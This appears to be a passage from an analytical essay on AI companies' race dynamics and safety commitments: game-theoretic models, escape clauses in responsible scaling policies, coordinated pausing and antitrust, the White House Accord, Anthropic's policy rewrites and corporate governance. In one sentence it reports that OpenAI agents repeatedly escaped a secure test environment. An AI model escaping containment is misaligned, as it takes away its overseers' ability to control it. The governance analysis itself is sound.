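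A could offer to pay B. Moving from fast to careful raises A's payoff by 2 and lowers B's by 1, so a payment of 1.5 would leave both better off. But competition authorities would object to a company paying a competitor to hold back its product. Without such a payment, someone else has to change B's payoffs. For instance, a government could penalise going fast.

### Which kind of rival AI companies face

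Karnofsky argued in February 2026 that the AI race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma. He thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by one company alone as an opportunity rather than a warning. He declined to name them and added that this could change.

But a reluctant rival would also see a lone pause as an opportunity, because B gets 4 by going fast against a careful A in either game. An eager rival differs in that it would turn down a verifiable offer to slow down together. Karnofsky may know of companies that would turn down such an offer, but we can't tell that from their likely reaction to a lone pause.

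Some of what people in the industry said later in 2026 sounds more like reluctance. In July, AI company employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In their statement, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

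This is fairly weak evidence, because agreeing in public commits a company to little, and even a rival eager to race gains by encouraging others to slow down. It also leaves out many competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that US companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead. One eager company near the front can spoil an agreement among several reluctant ones, since each of them has to worry about it too.

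Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, argues that a race with extinction at stake may be easier to stop than a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country puts the chance of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its competitor does, and perhaps 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks sensible if the competitor is going to rush, but it adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction if the competitor is going to wait.

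A country would rush against a patient competitor only if it thought that competitor's victory was little better than extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by its own side 1, a world led by the other side v, and a shared world halfway between the last two. If neither side rushes, the outcome is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 on average. Rushing alone is worth 0.5, so waiting is better whenever v is more than about 0.11.

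This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side's best move is to do what it expects the other to do, so expectations can decide the outcome. A company that tells everyone its rivals will never slow down gives those rivals a reason not to slow down. Carlsmith admits that the argument fails for anyone who doesn't believe in the danger, because such people will rush whatever others do and won't want an agreement either.

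A lot depends on what rivals believe. Strong evidence of danger would make both companies going fast look worse to an eager rival, and might turn it into a reluctant one. But in the grey zone, a company may have good reason to be careful long before it has evidence that would persuade a sceptical competitor.

### A model of pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can pledge to be careful. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. A careful developer spends a little on precautions each round and moves at speed 1. A fast one skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings.

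Say the prize is worth 100 per round at normal speed, s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If we ignore the small sums developers earn along the way, two careful developers get 50 each. Two fast ones get 30 each, which is half of 150 multiplied by their 40% chance of avoiding disaster. When a fast developer races a careful one, the fast one gets 60 and the careful one gets nothing, so this is again a prisoner's dilemma.

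A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. Some developers keep their pledge and punish partners who break theirs, some keep it but leave the punishing to others, and some pledge and cheat. The rest refuse to pledge, and either go fast openly or are careful anyway. Either the other developer or an outside institution can punish a cheat, which slows the cheat down. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to pledge and went fast. Han and colleagues worked out which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy their more successful peers.

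The outcome depends on the risk of disaster and on how many times faster a developer moves by cutting corners (s). Developers as a group do best by going fast if the risk is below 1 − 1/s, and carefulness spreads without help if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). Between those two levels, they would all gain if everyone were careful, but without pledges or penalties they drift towards going fast.

| Speed of a fast developer | Going fast is best for the group below | Carefulness spreads unaided above |
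| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 9% risk | 70% risk |
| 1.5 | 33% risk | 78% risk |
| 3 | 67% risk | 89% risk |

Pledges help in the range between the two percentages. In the lower part of that range, developers who keep their pledges and punish cheats come to dominate. They get 50 when they meet each other. When they meet someone who refuses to pledge, they go fast too, so the refuser gets no advantage over them. Their strategy is A's conditional promise with a penalty for lying. In the upper part, developers who are careful without pledging become the most common.

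When the risk is low, most developers refuse to pledge, and they go fast. Han and colleagues count this as a good result because being careful would only slow developers down. A rule that punished everyone who went fast, effectively and with little loss to whoever enforced it, would also suppress fast development in these low-risk cases, which is the over-regulation in the paper's title.

The penalties in the model are severe. In the main examples, punishment cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the other developer by 0.3, that developer still moves at 0.7 and stays ahead. If it slows the developer by 1, the developer stops, and some cheats survive. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing, though a weaker penalty worked less well in the range where pledges matter.

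In the model, developers can see that a partner has cheated and slow it down while the race is still on, and no developer can rewrite its pledge halfway through. Real promises by AI companies have had neither safeguard. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could ensure compliance, or that cheats could lose some of their reputation. The model gives no reason to expect a pledge to work without one or the other, because a developer that pledges and then cheats can exploit partners who are careful only with those who have pledged.

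The model also measures success by the developers' own winnings. By this measure, if fast developers move at three times the normal speed, going fast is the best outcome for the group even at a 60% risk of disaster. That might be tolerable if the disaster were a failed product, but not if it killed people outside the race. Counting harm to them would move the lower boundary down, perhaps almost to zero. The paper doesn't cover long races, in which the money earned along the way matters more than the prize at the end.

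### The wording of escape clauses

Written policies have mostly dealt with rivals through escape clauses. To use the clause in METR's 2023 proposal, a developer would have to believe that other developers' scaling posed an unacceptably high risk, and have tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe and say that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks.

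Anthropic's first policy, published the same month, had a much narrower exception. It allowed for loosening the restrictions only in an extreme emergency where AI would help in the defence, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe.

The second policy, of October 2024, replaced the rogue state with any other frontier developer. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that it would then add little to the total risk. Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment gave an even looser example, which would release a company from its commitments whenever someone not bound by them was close to building a more capable model. That could be true most of the time in a tight race.

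In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer has developed or released a system with high-risk capabilities without comparable protection. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must stay more protective than the other developer.

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic had to be careful unless a rival's conduct released it. Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reverses this structure, requiring a delay only in two competitive situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with comparable models can make such arguments, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions before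 continuing. Both requirements apply to models that have crossed the AI research threshold or will soon.

| Policy | Who judges the rival | Evidence needed | What the company must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's proposal, 2023 | The developer | Its own belief that rivals pose an unacceptable risk and that other remedies have failed | To staff, board and state authorities: that it is using the clause and that its scaling is unsafe |
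| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, after consulting governments | An extreme emergency, with catastrophe likely and imminent | The case for loosening, publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | The overall risk from AI, including its own models; it must also press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has already done it | The change itself, and information showing that it remains more protective |
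| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | How it compares with rivals, if it relies on the comparison to justify a high risk |

In every case, the company that would benefit from the exception decides whether it applies. Only Anthropic's first policy required the company to consult anyone outside it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds an internal check. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report justifying that decision. The report must also explain what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

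The reversal matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its cases applies. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that it has a clear lead. This is probably not "clear evidence", so the 2026 policy doesn't require it to delay. The 2024 policy probably would have, because a 30% chance that a reckless rival had caught up would probably not have been enough to release Anthropic from the required safeguards.

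Two companies with Anthropic's current policy could also both carry on without breaking a promise, if each is waiting for strong evidence that the other is careful and neither has it. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic would announce it if it achieved strong protection against misaligned models, and would offer to share privately any evidence it couldn't publish. If every company did this, he thought, the commitments could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom. But he saw them mainly as a statement of intentions and expected little benefit or harm from the current wording. He didn't want to be forced into a costly pause just because a competitor's safeguards were hard to see.

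Since April 2026, Anthropic has also stated in the appendix that it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This describes its attitude rather than making a promise, and it would be hard to show that the company had failed to consider a pause strongly enough.

OpenAI's clause has the strictest standard of evidence, but it can still lead every company to weaken its safeguards. Suppose a careless company's filters stop 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%. OpenAI could let its figure fall to 30% and still be more protective than that company. If other companies had similar clauses, they could then justify weakening their own filters by comparing themselves with OpenAI. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI also judges whether it has met that requirement.

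Most of these clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others already impose. The argument is often reasonable for misuse, because once a terrorist can use one company's unfiltered model, an equally capable unfiltered model from another company adds little risk. It is much less convincing for accidents. If each of two companies independently has a 5% chance of catastrophically losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, nearly twice the risk from one alone. A good escape clause would therefore treat misuse and accidents differently, but none of these does so explicitly.

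METR's clause has one advantage over its successors, which is that invoking it is embarrassing. A company would tell staff, directors and officials that its own work is unsafe only under real pressure, so the clause works like Lohmann's costly override. But the embarrassment also gives the company a reason to rewrite the policy instead. A stronger clause might keep METR's announcement and OpenAI's standard of evidence, let an outsider judge the rival, and expire after a few months unless the company could show that the rival was still a threat.

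### Pausing alone

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic makes the usual argument against pausing alone. If one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

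How much a company loses by pausing depends on its lead over rivals. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead", when a company uses time it has gained on its rivals, and dropping out of the race. A company six months ahead can spend most of that time on safety without falling behind, which is roughly what Appendix A would require of Anthropic. A company with no lead has to drop out if it pauses. But Carlsmith points out that it could still do safety research and share it, probably with more of its resources than before. Dropping out would most hurt research that needs the most advanced models.

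Karnofsky also mentioned that a company might pause alone regardless of the results, because it had decided that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else was going to. He accepted that a lone pause could one day be right on such grounds, but he doubted that anyone could specify the right circumstances in advance.

The main argument for a company pausing alone is that the pause would be a credible warning. Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, and a company selling AI may benefit from saying so. Giving up $400m is harder to explain as marketing. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous, and that its developer would pause 60% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't. After seeing a pause, they should put the chance of danger at 72%. If companies often passed off product delays as safety pauses,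 raising the 10% to 40%, a pause would raise the officials' estimate only to 39%.

Karnofsky doubted that officials would react this way. He expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, spur on its competitors, and probably help them raise money and recruit staff. He also thought that an offer to stop is more convincing from a company that is winning, just as a chess player with the better position is better placed to offer a draw. That is a good reason not to drop out early, but also a reason for the leader to make the offer while it is still ahead.

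The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma give a rough idea of how likely a pause must be to succeed before it is worth trying. If A pauses and nobody follows, it gets 0 instead of 1. If the pause persuades everyone to be careful, it gets 3. A should therefore pause if the chance of persuading them is more than one in three, but a chance that high seems optimistic. If the pause is short, so that A loses only 0.2 when it fails, a chance of about 9% is enough. A company that wanted to warn people could promise to stop for a few weeks and publish its evidence, then resume if nobody joined in. It would give up much less than in an open-ended pause, and the warning would perhaps be nearly as informative, though others would soon ignore companies that repeated it too often.

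### Pausing together

In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a way to keep a company that finds a danger from having to stop alone. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify the others, who would pause related work. The developers would study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only once they had met agreed safety conditions.

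A leader that reports a dangerous capability under this scheme keeps its lead, because everyone stops at once. It still has some reason to test leniently, since a failed test costs it money, but much less reason than if its rivals could use the pause to overtake it. The scheme depends on the other companies actually stopping related work. "Related" would need a careful definition, because two companies can reach the same capability by different methods.

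Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the loosest, each company faces public pressure to pause but decides for itself whether to do so. In another, the companies agree on when they will all pause. In a third, they hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires testing and pausing. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but see competition law as a serious obstacle.

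Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be making such an agreement, whatever their motive. The prisoner's dilemma table lists only the companies' payoffs, so customers might object to an outcome that is better for both companies. Two companies that move from 1, 1 to 3, 3 could be making the world safer or just avoiding the expense of competing.

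Four consumers made this objection in court on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages for paying subscribers nationwide. With invented numbers, if a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600m in triple damages, more than the $400m cost of the precaution in the earlier examples.

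The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses, and alleges that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

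These are allegations, and the companies may have good answers to them. Saying in public that you would like everyone to slow down is different from agreeing to do it. Even so, the case shows that making a promise credible can conflict with keeping it legal. A conditional promise works best if A states its terms publicly, B publicly accepts them, and both can check that the other is complying. A plaintiff would use those same steps to prove an agreement.

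According to Huamani, the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. An unconditional promise is therefore the safest in court, but it gives A the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's Appendix A falls between an unconditional promise and an agreement with rivals. Anthropic wrote it alone and it needs nobody's agreement, but its terms depend on what competitors do. An independent auditor might reduce the legal risk, since competitors could learn whether a rival had passed a test without exchanging technical plans or launch dates. They would still need a lawful way to act on what they learned.

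Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from a slowdown if global peers agreed and someone could enforce it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration suspected them of trying to protect their market position. That suspicion is fair whenever a group of leading companies asks to be excused from competing. A narrow exemption would partly address it, for example one that covered only pauses triggered by a failed safety test and ended on a fixed date.

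### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the lawsuit, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

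The accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

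None of this has legal force. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

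The accord's reported terms leave out the hard parts of a joint promise: a danger threshold, a duty to delay a model, and any condition tying one company's precautions to another's. The signatories, none of them Chinese companies, declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of coordinated pausing. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices. Signing therefore required little of them, and an eager rival could sign as readily as a reluctant one.

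The timing also offers some evidence about whether a lone pause works as a warning. Three days before the signing, Fortune had reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. This was a costly step by a leading company, and Washington responded to the run of incidents by endorsing self-regulation. The case gives some support to Karnofsky's doubts about how the government of the day would react. One case can't show that costly warnings don't work, though, particularly since OpenAI was dealing with its own accident rather than trying to persuade anyone.

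The accord could still help companies see what their rivals do. Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors only if it has strong evidence about every relevant one, and outside auditors at five developers could supply some of that evidence. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could make the auditors' findings comparable. But each company's auditors reportedly answer to its own board. Competitors will learn the findings only if the company chooses to share them, and nothing in the reported terms protects a company that does so from another antitrust claim.

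## Deciding who may waive or rewrite the promise

The board committees and auditors in the White House Accord can only hold a company to the policy it has at the time. If the company can change that policy on the morning of a launch, it never has to break it. In the earlier example, the company rewrote its policy because doing so cost $100m, while the delay would have cost $400m. The trust it would have lost by breaching the policy made no difference. A promise that a company can amend at will therefore binds it only when amending the promise would cost more than keeping it.

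Banning amendments altogether would be a mistake. Anthropic's first policy set a testing interval so short that the work was rushed, and it named tests that the company replaced within about a year. The amendment rules should make it easy to fix problems like these but hard to drop a precaution just because it has become expensive.

### Rules for changing the text

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the board. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the same person can both interpret the policy and propose changes to it.

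This rule specifies who proposes changes and who approves them, but it lacks several protections that a drafter could add. The company can publish a change on the day it takes effect, without telling anyone outside in advance. Changes that weaken the policy take effect as quickly as changes that strengthen it. The company can also amend a threshold just before a model reaches it.

A notice period would give staff, journalists and regulators time to object before the board votes, which makes a bad amendment more embarrassing. A side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts would help them spot the change. Delaying when a weaker text takes effect also reduces what the company gains from it. Suppose the filters need ten more weeks and each week of waiting costs $40m, for the same $400m total as before. If the weaker text applies at once, the company pays $100m to rewrite the promise and comes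 out $300m ahead. If it applies only after six weeks, the company saves just four weeks of waiting, or $160m, and comes out $60m ahead. If the delay is longer than seven and a half weeks, rewriting costs more than it saves, and the company keeps its promise.

The company could get around this by announcing the weakening months before it expects to need it, though that would give its critics time to respond. A bar on weakening the text once a threshold is near would close this loophole, but someone has to decide what counts as near, and a company that wants to amend will say the threshold is still far off. Fixed dates for amendments avoid that argument. For example, a company could allow itself to loosen its policy only once a year, with effect from the following year.

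Someone must also decide which changes weaken the promise. The manager who wants to replace unfinished filters with identity checks would call the change an improvement, and might be right. A workable test is whether the change would let any model launch or continue training sooner than the old text allows. If it would, the delay applies unless an outside body agrees to waive it.

California's SB 53 already sets a minimum for disclosure. If a large developer materially changes the safety framework the law requires, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so rewriting its voluntary policy may not trigger this requirement.

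### The rewrite of February 2026

The most important test of these rules so far is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. A reader could fairly conclude, as GovAI did, that the company would stop if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe.

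Version 3.0 removed that language. It moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and kept a duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors. GovAI points out that the old commitment was also conditional, because of its escape clause.

Some of Anthropic's promises don't depend on anyone else. The company still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises to protect staff who report violations of the policy, and to pay for a yearly outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet even these commitments.

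Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. It said it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It chose instead to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". In terms of the earlier condition, the company made the change while A, the cost of openly rewriting, was probably still fairly low. That was more honest than waiting for the week of a launch, but a company that only wanted to escape its commitments with little penalty would have done the same.

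The amendment rule required the board's approval and the Trust's advice. It did not require Anthropic to publish that advice, so outsiders who know only that the Trust was consulted can infer little about whether the trustees supported the change.

Four more versions followed in the next 134 days.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the AI research threshold; changed how the company uses internal feedback on risk reports; stated that it may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover |
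| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust ask for outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for the Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; changed when the company must analyse a single model's risks between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again; required unredacted risk reports to go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; required the company to disclose redactions |

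Most of these changes are routine, and version 3.2 strengthened the policy. Under version 3.4, the public now learns when Anthropic has removed something from a risk report, but fewer employees may see what it removed. Anthropic explained that some of the material was sensitive and that the company was growing. That concern is reasonable, but employees are also the people best placed to notice a misleading report.

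One small change shows why outsiders need the full comparison. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic said that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each draft risk report. By version 3.4, it promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The changelog for version 3.1 mentions a change to internal feedback. But the note on Anthropic's policy page that April described only two other updates and "smaller edits for style and clarity", so someone who read only the note would have missed the change.

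Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for each of these four versions. In May 2026, its policy page had none for version 3.0, and the changelog entry for 3.0 was two sentences long, with a link to the announcement. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but the company could have listed every commitment in the old text and said whether it had kept, changed or dropped each one. GovAI's staff did much of that work instead.

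Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does better, with a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including the two revised thresholds. When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still current. The company had gone almost five months without a new version, even though it found in November that it had met the AI research threshold. It had little reason to change the text, because that finding required little that it hadn't already planned.

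### Amendments close to a threshold

Anthropic has changed its policy at least three times when a threshold was close. In May 2025, eight days before activating its security standard, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. On 10 February 2026, it said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, and two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy abolished that threshold. On 8 July, it narrowed the definition of the new research threshold. METR later judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after this change had already crossed the new threshold.

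GovAI notes that the February change also removed the company's AI R&D-4 commitment to make an affirmative case about the risks from misalignment, though its risk reports may cover some of the same ground.

None of these changes proves bad faith. People find a definition's flaws when they are about to apply it, because that is when they examine it most closely. The July change resolved a real ambiguity about whether fast AI research counts if overall progress stays steady. But a company trying to escape its commitment would also change the definition at these moments. Approval by someone with no interest in the launch would let the company fix a bad definition without leaving people to wonder about the timing.

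If Anthropic had been required to wait six months before weakening its commitments, it could have been just as open about its reasons in February, but the old terms would have applied until late August. During those months, it would have had to either rule out AI R&D-4 for each new model or make the affirmative case. Anthropic would probably answer that its sabotage risk reports already covered much of this.

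### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some critics thought the rewrite broke a promise. Oliver Habryka, who is active in the AI safety community and has often criticised Anthropic, said its employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He recalled that when he complained that Anthropic had broken an earlier, vaguer assurance about not pushing AI capabilities forward, staff disputed this and pointed him to the policy as the explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because they expected Anthropic to pause if the danger grew too great.

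Habryka objected mainly to the amendment rule. He argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever its leaders decide that pausing is a bad idea. He thought the company should have said from the start that the policy described its current intentions and that it reserved the right to change them.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to a unilateral pause, and that the company was responsible for that. But he said he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally, as other new projects he had worked on had. He saw the policies as a way to build agreement about when AI would be too dangerous, which governments would then turn into rules for everyone, and had never seen a voluntary pause by one company as the main aim. He also said he had seen few specifics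 about who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of it.

Karnofsky's earlier writing supports much of this. In his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, he discussed escape clauses and looked ahead to regulation. But he joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, so his intentions are weak evidence of what the company led people to believe in 2023. Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its first policy. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and some critics objected that people with a financial interest in the company were explaining why it needed fewer restrictions. These ties are relevant to how much weight to give his account of what the company intended, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

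Much of the disagreement arises because there were two promises. The written one included a procedure for changing it, and there is no sign that Anthropic violated that procedure. The spoken one, if Habryka's account is accurate, was that the company had given up some of its freedom to choose, which is hard to reconcile with the rewrite. His account is one side's memory of private conversations, but Karnofsky's concession makes it more believable. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, people who took jobs because of the promise acted in the first period and couldn't get those years back when the company chose again in the second.

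Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, cautiously sided with Anthropic. They thought the company had three options if it could not build the required safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more transparency. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

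They also expected drawbacks. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic's promises and might discount its new ones. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own without adding any transparency. A company that admitted to an unacceptable risk in a report but carried on would also attract much less attention than one that paused.

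This argument is convincing if the promise was already empty. But Anthropic's critics could reply that a company can make any promise empty by letting people know that it won't keep it, and then get credit for admitting this. Being honest about a broken plan is better than concealing it, though it leaves open whether the company should have kept the plan and how easily it should have been able to drop it.

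Investors still bought into Anthropic after the rewrite. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company raised $81bn in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. This suggests that Anthropic could change its policy and still raise money without much difficulty, though it doesn't show what staff or safety researchers thought.

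### A delay that the company chose

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

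Anthropic paused for six weeks when its policy didn't require it to, as version 3.1 had said it remained free to do. Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, and rivals had made no public commitment to match it. The pause is evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept some delay, and that it didn't drop its commitment simply to avoid one.

But outsiders could hardly have counted on the delay. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from a close reading of the company's share prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. People can plan around a promise, but they learn about a voluntary delay only when the company announces it. The delay also came when the chief executive wanted one, whereas self-binding is meant for the occasions when he doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic would stop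 if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, and he describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, the same people who start a delay can apparently end it.

### Bodies that hold the decision

One remedy is to give the decision to people who don't run the company. OpenAI tried the most direct version of this. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled the company, and its board could dismiss the chief executive and choose its own future members, while investors had no vote. On 17 November that year, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

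More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, most of them prepared to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and nobody had legally overruled it, but using that power threatened to destroy the company it was supposed to oversee.

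The dispute wasn't about a written safety threshold, so it doesn't show what would happen if a board enforced one. Staff might have been more willing to support a board that pointed to a published promise and a failed test. But many of them also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that Altman's dismissal had put at risk. An outside body therefore needs employees' support, or at least an explanation that could win it, before it uses its power.

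Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works through the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors. That number is now four out of seven. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial interest in the company, and that they can generally elect and remove these directors.

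Anthropic's existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. This keeps the choice away from management. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal, so a majority could remove a dissenter within a year by not renewing their term.

In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees might recognise a self-serving amendment without much technical knowledge, but they would need expert help to judge whether a new threshold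 was looser than the old one.

The Trust's majority on the board can also be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in early October the Trust had filled only three of its four seats. The other three directors included Daniela Amodei and Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could break ties. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a weaker safety policy and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have passed a change he had himself proposed. The Trust could remove this weakness by filling its vacant seat, though Zinner notes that one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

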